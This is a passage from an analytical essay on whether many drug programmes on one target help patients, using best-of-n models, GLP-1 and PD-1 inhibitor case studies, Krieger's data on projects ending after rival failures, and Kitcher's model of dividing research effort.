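If some followers are better than the first drug and some are worse, making more attempts should raise the quality of the best one. A simple model gives an idea of how quickly. Suppose that each attempt produces a drug whose quality is a random draw from a normal distribution, that the draws are independent, and that doctors can tell which drug is best and prescribe only that one. The expected quality of the best of *n* drugs, in standard deviations above the mean, is then

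E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

Here φ(x) is the density of the normal distribution at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The integral adds up every possible value of the best drug, weighted by the chance that one of the *n* drugs has that value and all the others fall below it.

| Independent attempts | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | Average gain per added attempt since the previous row | Chance that the next attempt is a new best |
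|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.29 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.075 | 1 in 11 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.018 | 1 in 51 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.003 | 1 in 201 |

The best drug keeps improving as more are tried, but the gain from each added attempt falls almost a hundredfold between the first few attempts and the last 150. Suppose, using invented numbers, that drugs in a class reduce weight by 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The best of five would reduce weight by about 13.5%, the best of 50 by about 16.7% and the best of 200 by about 18.2%. The last 150 attempts would add 1.5 points, which might still be worth having for a disease as common as obesity but is a small gain from 150 drug programmes.

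The last column of the table doesn't depend on the normal distribution, because if the attempts are independent and equally promising, each has the same chance of being the best so far. The distribution does affect the size of the gains. If quality occasionally takes extreme values, as it might when a team tries something really new, the rare new best can be a large improvement, and the returns fall more slowly.

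The assumption of independence is the least realistic one. According to *Drug-development, dose-selection, rational combinations from bench-to-bedside*, the starting molecules for follow-on drugs often come from somebody else's patent application. Near-copies of one molecule share most of its strengths and faults, so they aren't independent attempts. If every pair of attempts has a correlation of ρ, the expected best is √(1 − ρ) times the figure in the table, because the shared part of quality is the same for every drug. With a correlation of 0.75, the multiplier is one half, and the best of 200 attempts is expected to be 1.37 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the best of seven independent attempts.

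If only one attempt in ten leads to an approved drug, and failure is unrelated to how good the drug would have been, 200 independent attempts produce about 20 approved drugs, and the expected best falls further, from 2.75 to 1.87. The model also omits harm from the drugs that turn out not to be best, such as cerivastatin, and doctors' difficulty in recognising the best one.

In other respects the model undervalues followers. It treats them as random draws from the same distribution, but a developer who knows what is wrong with the first drug can set out to fix it, as developers did in moving from two injections a day to one a week. Patients also differ, so a class may need several good drugs. These points apply much less to close copies than to followers that deliberately change something or suit patients whom the earlier drugs fail.

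### What the order of entry shows

Several consultancies have studied whether it pays to be first in a drug class or best, and their results are sometimes used as evidence that followers improve on the original. In *Pharma's first-to-market advantage*, a McKinsey analysis, Cha and Yu (2014) examined 492 launches in 131 classes between 1986 and 2012. They compared each drug's share of sales in the tenth year after the first launch with an equal split among all the entrants. The first drug's share was 6 percentage points higher than an equal split, but the first drug led the market in fewer than half of the classes.

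Followers would lead most classes even if launch order made no difference, because a class has only one first drug and usually several later ones. Given the class sizes in the McKinsey data, the first drug would lead in about a third of them. The first drug's advantage was 10 points for launches since 2000 and 5 points for earlier ones. A head start of three years or more helped considerably, but one of a year or less did not help.

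Schulze and Ringel of Boston Consulting Group reached a similar view in *What Matters Most in Biopharma Commercial Success?* They write that being best had historically been as good as being first, but that this had become less true by 2013. Reuters Events' *Which Is More Important for Commercial Success* describes the underlying study, which covered 53 drugs in 15 classes. Followers with a strong therapeutic advantage achieved about 38% of their potential value if they launched two to five years after the first drug, and about 17% if they launched later than that. Atorvastatin was an exception, launching nine years after the first statin and reaching twice the peak annual sales of any other drug in the class.

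All these studies measure sales, which are a poor guide to how much patients benefit. Cha and Yu found that a first drug from a large company did more than 10 points better than an equal split, while a first drug from any other company did worse than one. Large companies may pick better drugs, but their sales forces probably explain a good deal of a gap this size. Timing also distorts sales, because a late drug with a real therapeutic advantage may sell badly if doctors are used to the older one. The studies show that followers often find buyers, but learning whether patients were better off requires trials like SURMOUNT-5 and PROVE-IT.

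### Whether followers lower prices

A follower that is no better than the first drug could still be useful if it made both cheaper. The evidence that this happens is weak, at least in the United States. Sarpatwari, DiBello and colleagues (2019), in *Competition and price among brand-name drugs in the same class*, reviewed the subject because of numerous reports that prices had risen after a competitor arrived. *Trends in Within-Class Changes in US Average Wholesale Prices for Brand-Name Medications* tracked list prices in five classes of drugs for chronic conditions from 2015 to 2020. Prices within a class rose together, and faster than prescription drug prices in general. Cancer drug prices can also rise despite competition. Novartis raised the yearly price of imatinib, a leukaemia drug, from $31,930 in 2005 to $118,000 in 2015, according to van der Gronde, Uyl-de Groot and Pieters (2017),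 in *Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs*, although rival drugs on the same target had arrived by then.

List prices exclude the rebates that manufacturers pay insurers, so competition may have lowered what insurers actually paid. But patients whose share of the cost depends on the list price would have gained little from that.

British data are more favorable to followers. *Trends in the costs of drugs launched in the UK* reports that follow-on drugs launched at an average of £151 for 28 days of treatment, compared with £768 for first-of-kind drugs. Much of that gap comes from comparing different diseases, since first-of-kind drugs were unusually common among colorectal cancer drugs. Within single diseases, the difference was statistically significant only for asthma and schizophrenia. The evidence is more convincing from nine classes where the researchers could follow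 both the first drug and later ones, because launch prices in those classes generally fell over time.

Lichtenberg and Philipson (2002), in *The Dual Effects of Intellectual Property Regulations*, estimated that rival patented drugs reduce the maker's return on a new drug at least as much as generic copies do. Three drug companies helped fund the work. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that prices fell, because a company also loses revenue when patients switch to a rival that charges the same.

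GLP-1 drugs have become much cheaper, because of both competition and government pressure. Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly, so it had a commercial reason to cut prices. From January 2027 it will lower its US list price to $675 a month. Becker's Hospital Review's *Novo Nordisk to lower list price of Wegovy, Ozempic in 2027* puts the reduction at about 50% for Wegovy, its semaglutide for obesity, and 35% for Ozempic. Patients who pay cash could already get most doses for $349, down from $499. The US government had also pressed both companies into agreements to lower prices. Varghese's *Anti-obesity drugs Ozempic, Wegovy costs plunge, makers rethink outlook* explains that the injections start at about $350 a month on a government website and should fall towards $245 over two years, and that the companies get certainty about tariffs in return. Medicare, the public insurance programme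 for older Americans, has also negotiated a price of $274 for semaglutide from 2027.

A rival drug does help buyers bargain, since an insurer can threaten to drop one drug only if it has another to offer. CVS Caremark, which manages drug benefits for many American employers, used this power over GLP-1 drugs when it stopped covering Lilly's Zepbound on its standard plans, then agreed in 2026 to bring it back. But two or three good drugs are enough for this, and it's not clear that a tenth would add much.

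### What the other 200 programmes contributed

The record so far supports the claim that later drugs can improve greatly on the first. It is less clear that having many competitors caused the improvement. Novo Nordisk developed liraglutide and semaglutide, and Eli Lilly developed tirzepatide and retatrutide. Both companies have made insulin since the 1920s and had as much expertise in diabetes as any other company. If these two companies produced most of the benefit, the class is good evidence of the value of having two strong competitors, but little evidence of the value of the rest of the 208 GLP-1 drugs that L.E.K. counted at the end of 2024.

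Defenders of crowding can point out that not everything came from the two leaders, Novo and Lilly. Lilly sells orforglipron, but Eli Lilly's *Foundayo and Zepbound now covered for millions of Americans* (2026) notes that the Japanese company Chugai discovered it and Lilly licensed it in 2018. Counting only sellers misses contributions like this. Smaller rivals may also have pushed the leaders to work faster, though Novo and Lilly were already competing with each other.

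Most of the 208 were still in development when L.E.K. counted them, so it is also too early to judge them, and one may turn out better than retatrutide. But that also means they can't have produced the gains people cite in their defence. Semaglutide and tirzepatide were already on the market by the end of 2024, and their success is probably why many of the newer programmes exist.

Tirzepatide also complicates the case because it acts on the GIP receptor as well as the GLP-1 receptor. If most of its advantage over semaglutide comes from GIP, then Lilly's best result came from adding a target, and it would be odd to count it as a success for staying on the same one. SURMOUNT-5 can't show whether it does, because the two molecules differ in other ways too. Adding a mechanism doesn't guarantee success either, as CagriSema shows. However, the drugs from exenatide to semaglutide all act on the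 GLP-1 receptor alone, and the later ones were both stronger and easier to take.

The premise therefore holds for a few early followers and for later ones that changed something important. It is much weaker for a company that starts work today on another weekly injection that targets only the GLP-1 receptor. Its drug would have to compete with tirzepatide, which beats semaglutide by 6.5 points, and possibly with retatrutide by the time it reached patients. The company could try to compete on price instead, but semaglutide's patents have begun to expire in some countries, so it would also face generic copies.

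## Parallel attempts: insurance, learning and the case of checkpoint inhibitors

A drug company can help patients even if its drug never becomes the best in its class. If a rival picks the wrong dose or the wrong patients, the company may still show that the target works, so it insures patients against the rival's mistakes. Everyone else working on the target can also learn from its trials and change their plans or stop early. Neither benefit would show up in a comparison of one finished drug with another.

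Parallel attempts are good insurance only when teams fail for separate reasons. Suppose a target is valid and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, a second team raises the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%, and five teams raise it to 97%. But if, as in the earlier example, there is a 40% chance that a shared obstacle makes every team fail, a second team raises the chance only from 50% to 58%, and no number of teams can raise it above 60%.

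A second team is most useful against errors of execution, because it may not repeat the first team's mistakes. Two trials of PD-1 drugs in lung cancer are a good example.

### Two trials of the same idea

Drugs that block PD-1 or PD-L1 free immune cells called T cells to kill tumour cells. *Overcoming resistance to anti-PD-1/PD-L1 therapy in cancer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from the cloning of PD-1 in 1992, through laboratory work in 2002 in which antibodies against PD-L1 restored T cells and slowed tumours, to the first US approval in 2014.

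By 2016 the evidence for the target in lung cancer was excellent. Remon, Besse and Soria (2017), in *Successes and failures*, count four phase 3 trials in which patients whose chemotherapy had stopped working lived longer on a PD-1 or PD-L1 drug than on more chemotherapy. Two of the trials tested Bristol-Myers Squibb's nivolumab and one tested Merck's pembrolizumab. Each company then asked whether its drug could replace chemotherapy as the first treatment.

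Merck and Bristol chose different patients for their trials. Merck's trial, KEYNOTE-024, admitted only people with PD-L1 on at least 50% of their tumour cells. Merck screened 1,942 patients to find them, and about 30% of those with usable samples met the cut-off. Bristol's trial, CheckMate-026, enrolled 541 patients with PD-L1 on at least 1% of tumour cells, according to *First-Line Immune-Checkpoint Inhibitors in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, and its main analysis covered the 423 with at least 5%. The lower cut-off would have given Bristol a much larger market if its drug had worked.

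| | KEYNOTE-024 (pembrolizumab) | CheckMate-026 (nivolumab) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 305 | 423 |
| PD-L1 cut-off | 50% | 5% |
| Tumours shrank, drug v chemotherapy | 44.8% v 27.8% | 26.1% v 33.5% |
| Median time to progression or death | 10.3 v 6.0 months | 4.2 v 5.9 months |
| Hazard ratio for progression or death (95% CI) | 0.50 (0.37–0.68) | 1.15 (0.91–1.45) |
| Hazard ratio for death (95% CI) | 0.60 (0.41–0.89) | 1.02 (0.80–1.30) |
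| Severe side effects | 26.6% v 53.3% | 17.6% v 50.6% |

A hazard ratio of 0.50 means that, at any given time, patients on pembrolizumab were progressing or dying at half the rate of those on chemotherapy. The benefit lasted, with 31.9% of the patients who started on pembrolizumab alive after five years, against 16.3% of those who started on chemotherapy (Merck, 2020). Nivolumab was easier to tolerate than chemotherapy but no more effective.

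Remon and colleagues think the split arose mainly from differences in patient selection. A later Merck trial, KEYNOTE-042, supports this view, because pembrolizumab looked far less effective in a broader group that included patients with PD-L1 on as little as 1% of tumour cells. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* gives the trial's hazard ratio for progression or death as 1.07, compared with 0.50 in KEYNOTE-024. Patients on pembrolizumab did live longer in KEYNOTE-042, but those with high PD-L1 accounted for most of the gain.

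However, the cut-off may not explain everything, because nivolumab did not clearly extend survival even in the CheckMate-026 patients who had PD-L1 on at least 50% of their tumour cells. *Immune checkpoint inhibitors for advanced non-small cell lung cancer* gives their hazard ratio for death as 0.90, with a confidence interval that easily includes no benefit. Bristol had not balanced the two arms for PD-L1 level. *Immunotherapy in the First-Line Setting in Wild-Type NSCLC* reports that 32% of the nivolumab arm had high PD-L1, against 47% of the chemotherapy arm, so patients with high levels may have differed between the arms in other ways too. CheckMate-026 also had more people who had never smoked, whose tumours tend to respond less well, and more than a third of its patients had already had radiotherapy.

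Chance could also explain the gap between 0.90 and 0.60. With intervals this wide, two equally good drugs would produce a gap at least that big about one time in eight. Patient selection probably explains a good deal of the gap, but the trials differed in too many other ways to show how much.

The exact cause of Bristol's failure matters less for insurance, because Merck did not have the same problem. In October 2016, the FDA approved Merck's pembrolizumab as a first treatment for patients with high PD-L1. Atezolizumab and cemiplimab later proved effective in similar patients, so another company would probably have succeeded without Merck. Merck, the second team, succeeded sooner, and a tenth team would have saved much less time than Merck did.

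The second company mattered for this insurance because it made its own decision about which patients to enrol. A second molecule was not strictly required, since Bristol could have run two trials of nivolumab with different cut-offs.

### How another drug's success helped Merck

Merck nearly missed its chance with pembrolizumab. The antibody came from Organon, a Dutch company, and the research charity LifeArc helped turn the original mouse version into one suitable for people. LifeArc's *Keytruda®* describes "much scepticism" at the time, after years of failed attempts to use the immune system against cancer. Schering-Plough bought Organon in 2007, Merck took over Schering-Plough in 2009, and the merged company gave the antibody little priority.

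In 2010 Bristol's ipilimumab became the first checkpoint inhibitor to prolong survival in a large trial, which tested it in people with advanced melanoma. By the usual account, this result persuaded Merck to take its PD-1 programme seriously again. That is plausible, though people tend to tidy up such stories afterwards, because a success of this kind should raise confidence far more than a failure lowers it. Merck later tested its PD-1 drug, pembrolizumab, against ipilimumab in melanoma. It reports that after ten years 34.0% of patients on pembrolizumab were alive, compared with 23.6% on ipilimumab.

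Ipilimumab blocks CTLA-4, a different checkpoint, so the information that helped Merck came from outside the PD-1 field. The drug was based on the same broader hypothesis that blocking a checkpoint lets T cells attack a tumour. This is good evidence that watching related trials is useful, but weaker evidence for having many teams on one target, because a single trial on a related target was enough to help Merck.

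### What companies do when a rival fails

Ipilimumab is one anecdote about a success, but there is systematic evidence on failures. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) used the Cortellis database to follow 10,639 projects, each pairing one drug with one disease, in phase 2 trials between 1997 and 2014. He recorded when rivals gave up in phase 2 or 3, and whether each rival shared the project's technology (the same target, acted on in the same way), its market (the same disease) or both. He ignored failures that came after a drug with the same technology had reached the market for that disease, since by then the target had been shown to work.

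Companies end projects for many reasons, so counting how many end soon after a rival's failure would prove little. Krieger therefore used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how often projects ended in the six months or so after such news with how often projects of the same age in the same disease area ended without it. Because the failures came at different times, projects that hadn't yet had the news could serve as the comparison group.

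Krieger reports that companies ended their own projects 23% more often after a rival with the same technology failed, although his coefficient implies about 32%. The increase was 109% when the rival also shared their market and 17% when it shared only the technology. A rival's failure in the same market with a different technology had no clear effect on average, even though it removed a competitor. Companies seem to treat a close rival's failure much more as bad news about the target than as a commercial opportunity.

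Projects on the same target might also fail together without companies learning from each other, if each company found the same fault in its own trial. To check this, Krieger looked only at projects in the early part of phase 2, when most companies would not yet have had their own results. The effect of a failure in the same market and technology was about as large as before. The smaller effect across different diseases lost statistical significance in several of these samples, so the evidence for it is weaker.

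Some companies said what had changed their minds. In 2018 Incyte announced that epacadostat, a cancer drug that blocks the enzyme IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing epacadostat's failure. Bristol-Myers Squibb stopped three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

The doubling is from a low base, since companies ended only 1.2% of the projects still in phase 2 in an average quarter. Even after the most relevant kind of failure, about 95 in 100 projects would still be going six months later. Continuing may be reasonable, because one failure can easily be due to the molecule or the trial.

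Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have spent another 1,683 project-quarters in phase 2, or 3.7% more. An average phase 2 trial lasts ten quarters and costs $13 million, so the extra time would have cost about $2.2 billion. Over 18 years, that averages about $120 million a year, enough for nine phase 2 trials, which is not much for a whole industry. The estimate leaves out phase 3 trials that companies may have avoided, so the true saving could be larger. But Krieger points out that he can't tell whether the decisions to stop were wise, and some companies may have abandoned good drugs.

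That possibility puts the two benefits in conflict. Some teams have to carry on after one has failed for the insurance to work, but learning saves money only if some of them stop. If every company with a PD-1 drug had concluded from CheckMate-026 that the target doesn't work in untreated lung cancer, and had stopped, they would have lost the insurance. Ideally, companies would respond strongly to a failure that counts against the target and weakly to one caused by poor execution, but they often can't tell which they are looking at.

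### Joining a race in order to watch it

The chance to learn from rivals can also make a crowded target more attractive to a newcomer. Krieger explains this through option value, the value of being able to stop after bad news.

Suppose a target has a 50% chance of being valid, and a drug aimed at a valid target works 60% of the time. A new project then has a 30% chance of success. If the project costs $100 million and a working drug is worth $300 million, a company on its own should expect to lose $10 million.

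Now suppose that a rival on the same target will report its results after the company has spent only $20 million. If the rival succeeds, the target must be valid, so the company's own chance rises to 60% and it pays to spend the other $80 million. If the rival fails, the chance falls to 17% and the company should stop. The rival succeeds 30% of the time, so in millions of dollars the project is now worth

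0.3 × (0.6 × 300 − 80) − 20 = 10.

A project that was not worth starting alone becomes worth starting when a rival is also making an attempt, assuming a second drug would be worth as much as the first. If the rival's success cut the value of the company's drug below about $244 million, the project would lose money again.

Krieger's data fit this account. Projects with more than five rivals on the same technology ended at a rate about 24% higher than others throughout phase 2, as one would expect if companies take weaker projects into trials when they can watch other companies' trials. But the comparison doesn't prove the account, because crowded targets may just be harder.

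A strategy that is good for the company may do little for patients. In the example, the company stops whenever its rival fails and continues only when a working drug already exists, so it provides no insurance against that failure. It can still add a better drug or some price competition, but those benefits alone have to justify the cost. Krieger acknowledges that such crowding can be "privately optimal" while leaving too little variety in research, and suggests subsidies for new lines of work. He also thinks companies and governments may sometimes want to encourage rivals to enter an uncertain new area together so that they can learn from one another.

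Learning from rivals also has practical limits. Companies didn't detectably change their phase 3 projects, where most of the trial money goes, in response to rivals' phase 2 failures. This may be sensible, because a company that has already completed phase 2 has better evidence of its own. But it means that rivals' early failures do the least to reduce spending in the most expensive phase.

Companies can also react less to each new result when more rivals are working on the same technology. When a drug with the same technology failed in a different disease, companies with few remaining rivals on that technology ended their own projects about 85% more often, while companies with many hardly reacted. Krieger suggests that those with many rivals were waiting for further results from the others. Waiting can be reasonable for each company, but all of them keep spending in the meantime.

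Finally, companies can learn only from what others disclose. Registries show which trials have started, and companies usually announce when a project ends, though some never do. They needn't publish the detailed findings, which may take years to appear. Among projects that Krieger could follow to an outcome or for eight years in phase 2, companies officially ended 37% and moved 20% into phase 3. Many of the remaining projects, more than 40% of the total, had probably been abandoned, but rival companies had no clear date or reason for the decision.

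### Diminishing returns in the PD-1 class

The PD-1 class kept growing long after its first successes. *PD-1 and PD-L1*, a review, counts 5,683 trials of these antibodies, up 278% since 2017, which implies a total of about 1,500 that year. Li and colleagues found 7,381 by April 2025. They also count 32 approved drugs worldwide, 21 of them approved in about the last four years. Chinese regulators were the first to approve 19 of the 32, and the FDA was the first to approve ten.

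Many of the newer antibodies do almost the same thing as the older ones. *A multicenter, real-world study on effectiveness and safety*, which compares such drugs, criticizes how little they differ and how companies duplicate one another's trials. It reports more than 150 companies running PD-1 or PD-L1 trials in China alone.

The number of trials exaggerates the duplication. *Emerging Trends in Immunotherapy for Cancer* cites an analysis in which 83% of active trials combined a PD-1 or PD-L1 drug with another treatment, such as chemotherapy or a drug against another target. Many of these trials tested the added treatment as much as the PD-1 or PD-L1 drug. TIGIT inhibitors, for instance, were tested largely in combination with PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs.

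Much of the class's success came from finding new uses for a few antibodies. *Anticancer Drugs Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Olivier, Haslam and Prasad, 2021) covers 332 US cancer drug approvals from 2009 to 2020, of which 65 were for antibodies against PD-1 or PD-L1. Since the FDA had approved only a handful of these antibodies, most of the 65 must have been further uses of drugs already on sale. Pembrolizumab now has 40 approved uses across 20 types of cancer. Extending a good drug to another cancer is work on a crowded target, but it doesn't require another company to make another antibody.

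The average approval also brought a fairly small benefit. Haslam, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The landscape of checkpoint inhibitors in oncology*, reviewed 103 US approvals of checkpoint inhibitors from 2011 to 2023. Trials behind 56 of them reported median survival in both groups, and the typical gain was 2.8 months. Medians understate the benefit of these drugs because they may not reflect the minority of patients who do extremely well, as the five-year results of KEYNOTE-024 show. More importantly, only six approvals rested on trials that compared the drug with another checkpoint inhibitor. The trials therefore provide a lot of evidence about whether the class works, but very little about what each new drug adds to it.

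In 2022 the FDA rejected Eli Lilly's application to sell sintilimab, a Chinese PD-1 antibody, for lung cancer in the United States. The main trial had enrolled patients only in China and compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, although American doctors by then routinely gave pembrolizumab with chemotherapy. The FDA recommended a trial in several regions that tested sintilimab against the current standard treatment and measured survival. The original trial could not show that sintilimab was equivalent to pembrolizumab, because nobody in it received pembrolizumab. Sintilimab may well be as good, and a cheaper equivalent would have been useful.

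### Adding a second target

The most promising recent PD-1 drugs are bispecific antibodies, single molecules that bind two targets. Ivonescimab blocks PD-1 and VEGF, a protein that tumours use to grow blood vessels. A lung cancer trial compared it directly with pembrolizumab, a kind of test that most followers avoid. According to Li and colleagues, the median time before patients' cancer progressed or they died was 11.1 months on ivonescimab and 5.8 months on pembrolizumab. That gap is bigger than the one between pembrolizumab and chemotherapy in KEYNOTE-024, and the result came about a decade after the class's first approvals.

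Improving overall survival is a harder test. Haslam and colleagues found that longer progression-free survival only weakly predicted longer overall survival in trials of checkpoint inhibitors, with an R² of 0.17. VEGF drugs also call for caution. In 2011 the FDA withdrew its approval of one, bevacizumab, for breast cancer because it slowed the disease without clearly helping patients live longer. If ivonescimab prolongs survival compared with pembrolizumab, it will be very good evidence that a crowded target can still yield large gains. Otherwise, its effect on progression will look much less important.

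Even if ivonescimab clearly improved survival, that would not justify the near-copies, because ivonescimab, like tirzepatide, adds a second target to a proven one. The choice of second target matters a great deal. Developers ended several trials of a molecule that blocks both PD-L1 and TGF-β, another protein that restrains the immune system, because it missed its goals.

But the near-copies may have contributed indirectly. Akeso, the Chinese company that developed ivonescimab, had already developed penpulimab, an ordinary PD-1 antibody that arrived years after pembrolizumab. If making penpulimab taught Akeso how to make ivonescimab, penpulimab was worth more than its direct benefit to patients.

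## Dividing effort: when the next team should go elsewhere

A company may learn something useful by developing a near-copy of a successful drug, but it might have achieved more with the same money and trial patients on another target. Nobody can observe that alternative, but a simple model can show which facts about it matter most.

### Why the less likely approach needs some people

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a group of chemists who all want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so they all use it. But only model-building would have worked, so the group never finds the structure.

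Each chemist picked the method most likely to succeed, much as a small firm with a single experiment does in *If You Had One Shot*. But a chemist's value to the group is marginal, meaning how much one more chemist adds to a method's chance of success given those already using it. The first few chemists raise that chance a lot and the fiftieth hardly at all, so at some point the next chemist would add more to the less likely method. The group does best when marginal values are about equal, because then nobody could improve the group's chances by switching.

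Kitcher, a philosopher of science, thinks the same holds for theories. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher argues that geology was better off for having this small minority. He also doesn't think it was bad that Joseph Priestley kept defending the phlogiston theory of burning after nearly every other chemist had dropped it. Priestley was wrong, so Kitcher's view doesn't depend on the minority turning out to be right.

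### Ten teams and two targets

Suppose that a target is valid with probability p, and that each team working on a valid target succeeds with probability s, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n teams succeeds is then p(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ). The nth team makes a difference only if the target is valid, the other n − 1 teams fail and the nth succeeds, so it adds

p · s · (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹

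to the chance of a first success. Kitcher uses the same curve in a different notation.

Suppose there are ten teams, with s = 0.3. Target A is valid with probability 0.6 and target B with probability 0.2. The targets concern different diseases, so their payoffs are separate, and a first drug for either would be worth the same. The table shows what each team adds, in percentage points.

| Team on the target | A, if p = 0.6 | A, if p = 0.95 | B, p = 0.2 |
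|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18.0 | 28.5 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 12.6 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| 3rd | 8.8 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| 4th | 6.2 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| 5th | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| 6th | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 7th | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 8th | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

Assigning the teams one at a time to whichever target gains more gives the best split. Seven teams end up on A and three on B, although six and four would be almost as good. With the seven-three split, an average of 0.68 targets get a first drug, compared with 0.58 if all ten teams work on A.

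If better evidence raises the probability that A is valid to 0.95, every team on A becomes more valuable, but the best split is still seven and three, because an eighth team on A would add 2.3 points and the third team on B adds 2.9. The split would be the same even if A were certain to be valid.

This happens because p multiplies the value of every team on A by the same amount, while each team already there cuts the value of the next by 30%. If fractions of a team were possible, the ideal gap between the two targets would be

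n(A) − n(B) = ln(p(A) / p(B)) / −ln(1 − s).

Raising A from 0.6 to 0.95 widens the gap from 3.1 teams to 4.4, which justifies moving about two thirds of a team to A. Stronger evidence alone therefore justifies little extra crowding on a target that was already promising.

A larger payoff can justify much more crowding than a higher probability of success can, because no probability can exceed 1, but a drug for one disease can easily be worth ten times as much as a drug for another. If A's payoff were ten times B's, all ten teams should work on A. Someone defending a crowded drug class would therefore do better to point to how much a drug for the disease would be worth than to the strength of the evidence.

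The harder it is to make a drug for a valid target, the more teams should work on the likelier target before any move to another. If each team has only a 10% chance, all ten teams should again work on A, because the tenth would add 2.3 percentage points there and the first team on B would add 2.0. With forty teams at the same odds, the best split is 25 on A and 15 on B. Better evidence that raised A's probability to 0.95 would move only two teams, making the split 27 and 13.

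Much also depends on the alternative. Booth's warning against big programmes on totally unvalidated targets is partly right. With s = 0.3, the first team on a target with a 2% chance of being valid adds 0.6 percentage points, which is less than the tenth team on A adds but more than the eleventh. With s = 0.1, the 2% target becomes the better choice from the 34th team onwards. Real companies don't know p or s this precisely, but if only a first success counted, classes with 200 drugs are so far past these thresholds that even quite large errors in p or s wouldn't change the choice.

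### What can justify more teams after a first success

Once one team has produced a working drug for target A, another team adds nothing to the chance of a first success there. Another team can still be worthwhile if it improves on the drug, lowers the price or provides useful information, but how promising the target looked beforehand is no longer a reason to add one. Having more drugs to choose from does improve the best one available, though by less with each addition.

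Information from another team is most valuable when the first success might be false. In *Novelty vs. Replicability*, Romero (2017) objects to models in which the first discovery brings all the benefit, because those models leave out the possibility that the discovery is false. He cites scientists at the drug company Amgen who tried to repeat 53 landmark preclinical cancer studies and succeeded with 11%. A company about to build on such a study has good reason to want a second laboratory to repeat it. But the benefit of repeating a result shrinks quickly. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, one successful trial raises the probability that a target is valid to 90%, and a second independent success raises it above 99%, so a third team would add very little.

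Companies move away from diseases that already have good, cheap drugs. In *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins (2014) estimate that a 10% increase in generic competition in a market reduces early-stage drug development there by 6–7%. The least productive research programmes account for more than their share of the fall, so some of the lost work probably had little value. However, companies are responding to lower profits, and generics usually arrive only when patents expire. Until then, a company can earn a lot from a drug that adds little to those already on sale.

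### Shared causes of failure

These calculations assume that teams on a valid target fail independently. Suppose instead that, as in the earlier examples, each target has a 40% chance of an obstacle that defeats every team using the usual method. If there is no obstacle, each team on a valid target has a 50% chance of success. A single team still succeeds on a valid target 30% of the time, so the first row of the table doesn't change. But the seventh team on A now adds only 0.3 points, compared with 2.1 before, because if the first six teams fail, the obstacle is probably there.

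The best split becomes six and four. If only A has this problem and teams on B still fail independently, it becomes five and five. The more teams on the favourite share a weakness, the sooner the next team should go elsewhere.

A team can also diversify by using an unusual method on a crowded target, which can be worth more than using a standard method on an empty one. Suppose six teams are using the usual method on A, and a seventh has a method that avoids the obstacle. If the seventh has the same 30% chance on a valid target, whether or not the obstacle exists, it would add 7.4 points, more than the first team on B would.

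### When both targets serve the same need

The split changes if A and B are two ways of treating the same disease and patients need only one of them. A success on B then matters only if every team on A has failed. If the validity of one target is independent of the other, and A has a 0.6 chance of being valid, the best split is eight teams on A and two on B, though seven and three gives almost the same chance of a treatment, about 61%.

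When A's probability is 0.95, all ten teams should work on A. Nine teams on A have a 91% chance of producing a drug, so putting the tenth on B would add half a percentage point, while putting it on A would add 1.2 points. Strong evidence therefore justifies complete convergence in this case. The earlier result that evidence hardly matters holds only when the alternative would provide a separate benefit.

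Kitcher deals with the overlap by assuming that at most one of the two methods can work. This restores the seven-three split when A's probability is 0.6. At 0.95, B can have at most a 5% chance of being valid, and even then one team should work on it.

Most real cases probably fall between drugs that meet separate needs and drugs that meet the same one. Two drugs for the same disease may suit different patients, or patients may benefit from taking both. Two targets may also depend on one hypothesis, as PD-1 and PD-L1 do, and then a team that moves from one to the other protects much less against failure than it appears to. A critic who says a crowded class deprived the alternatives of resources should therefore say whether those alternatives would have helped other patients or only replaced the drugs the class produced.

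### Approaches that need a critical mass

A new approach sometimes yields very little until several teams have built the tools and methods it needs. Kitcher allows for this with an S-shaped curve, on which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Suppose A and B each need five teams to reach their full chance of success, 60% and 20%, and gain nothing from a sixth. Ten teams should then split evenly between them. But if all ten start on A and one moves to B, that team has only a 2% chance of success on this curve.

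A funder who paid for that one team would probably see it fail and might conclude that B was hopeless. Paying for five teams would give B a 20% chance of success without reducing A's chances. Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory directors can sometimes help here because they can move a whole group at once.

The same curve can also favour crowding. If there were only ten teams and each approach needed all ten to reach its full chance of success, it would be best to put them all on A, because splitting them would leave both efforts too small. Whether a neglected approach deserves one team, several or none depends partly on how much each added team would raise its chance of success, which people outside the field may find hard to judge.

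### Why competition can put too many teams on the favourite

Kitcher also asks what happens if scientists care only about winning a prize. In his model, everyone using a method that succeeds has an equal chance of the prize, so a crowded method becomes less attractive even to someone who expects it to work. In the ten-team example with separate payoffs, nine prize-seeking teams would settle on A and one on B. That yields 0.64 first drugs on average, compared with 0.58 if all ten teams chose A, the method more likely to succeed, and 0.68 with the best split.

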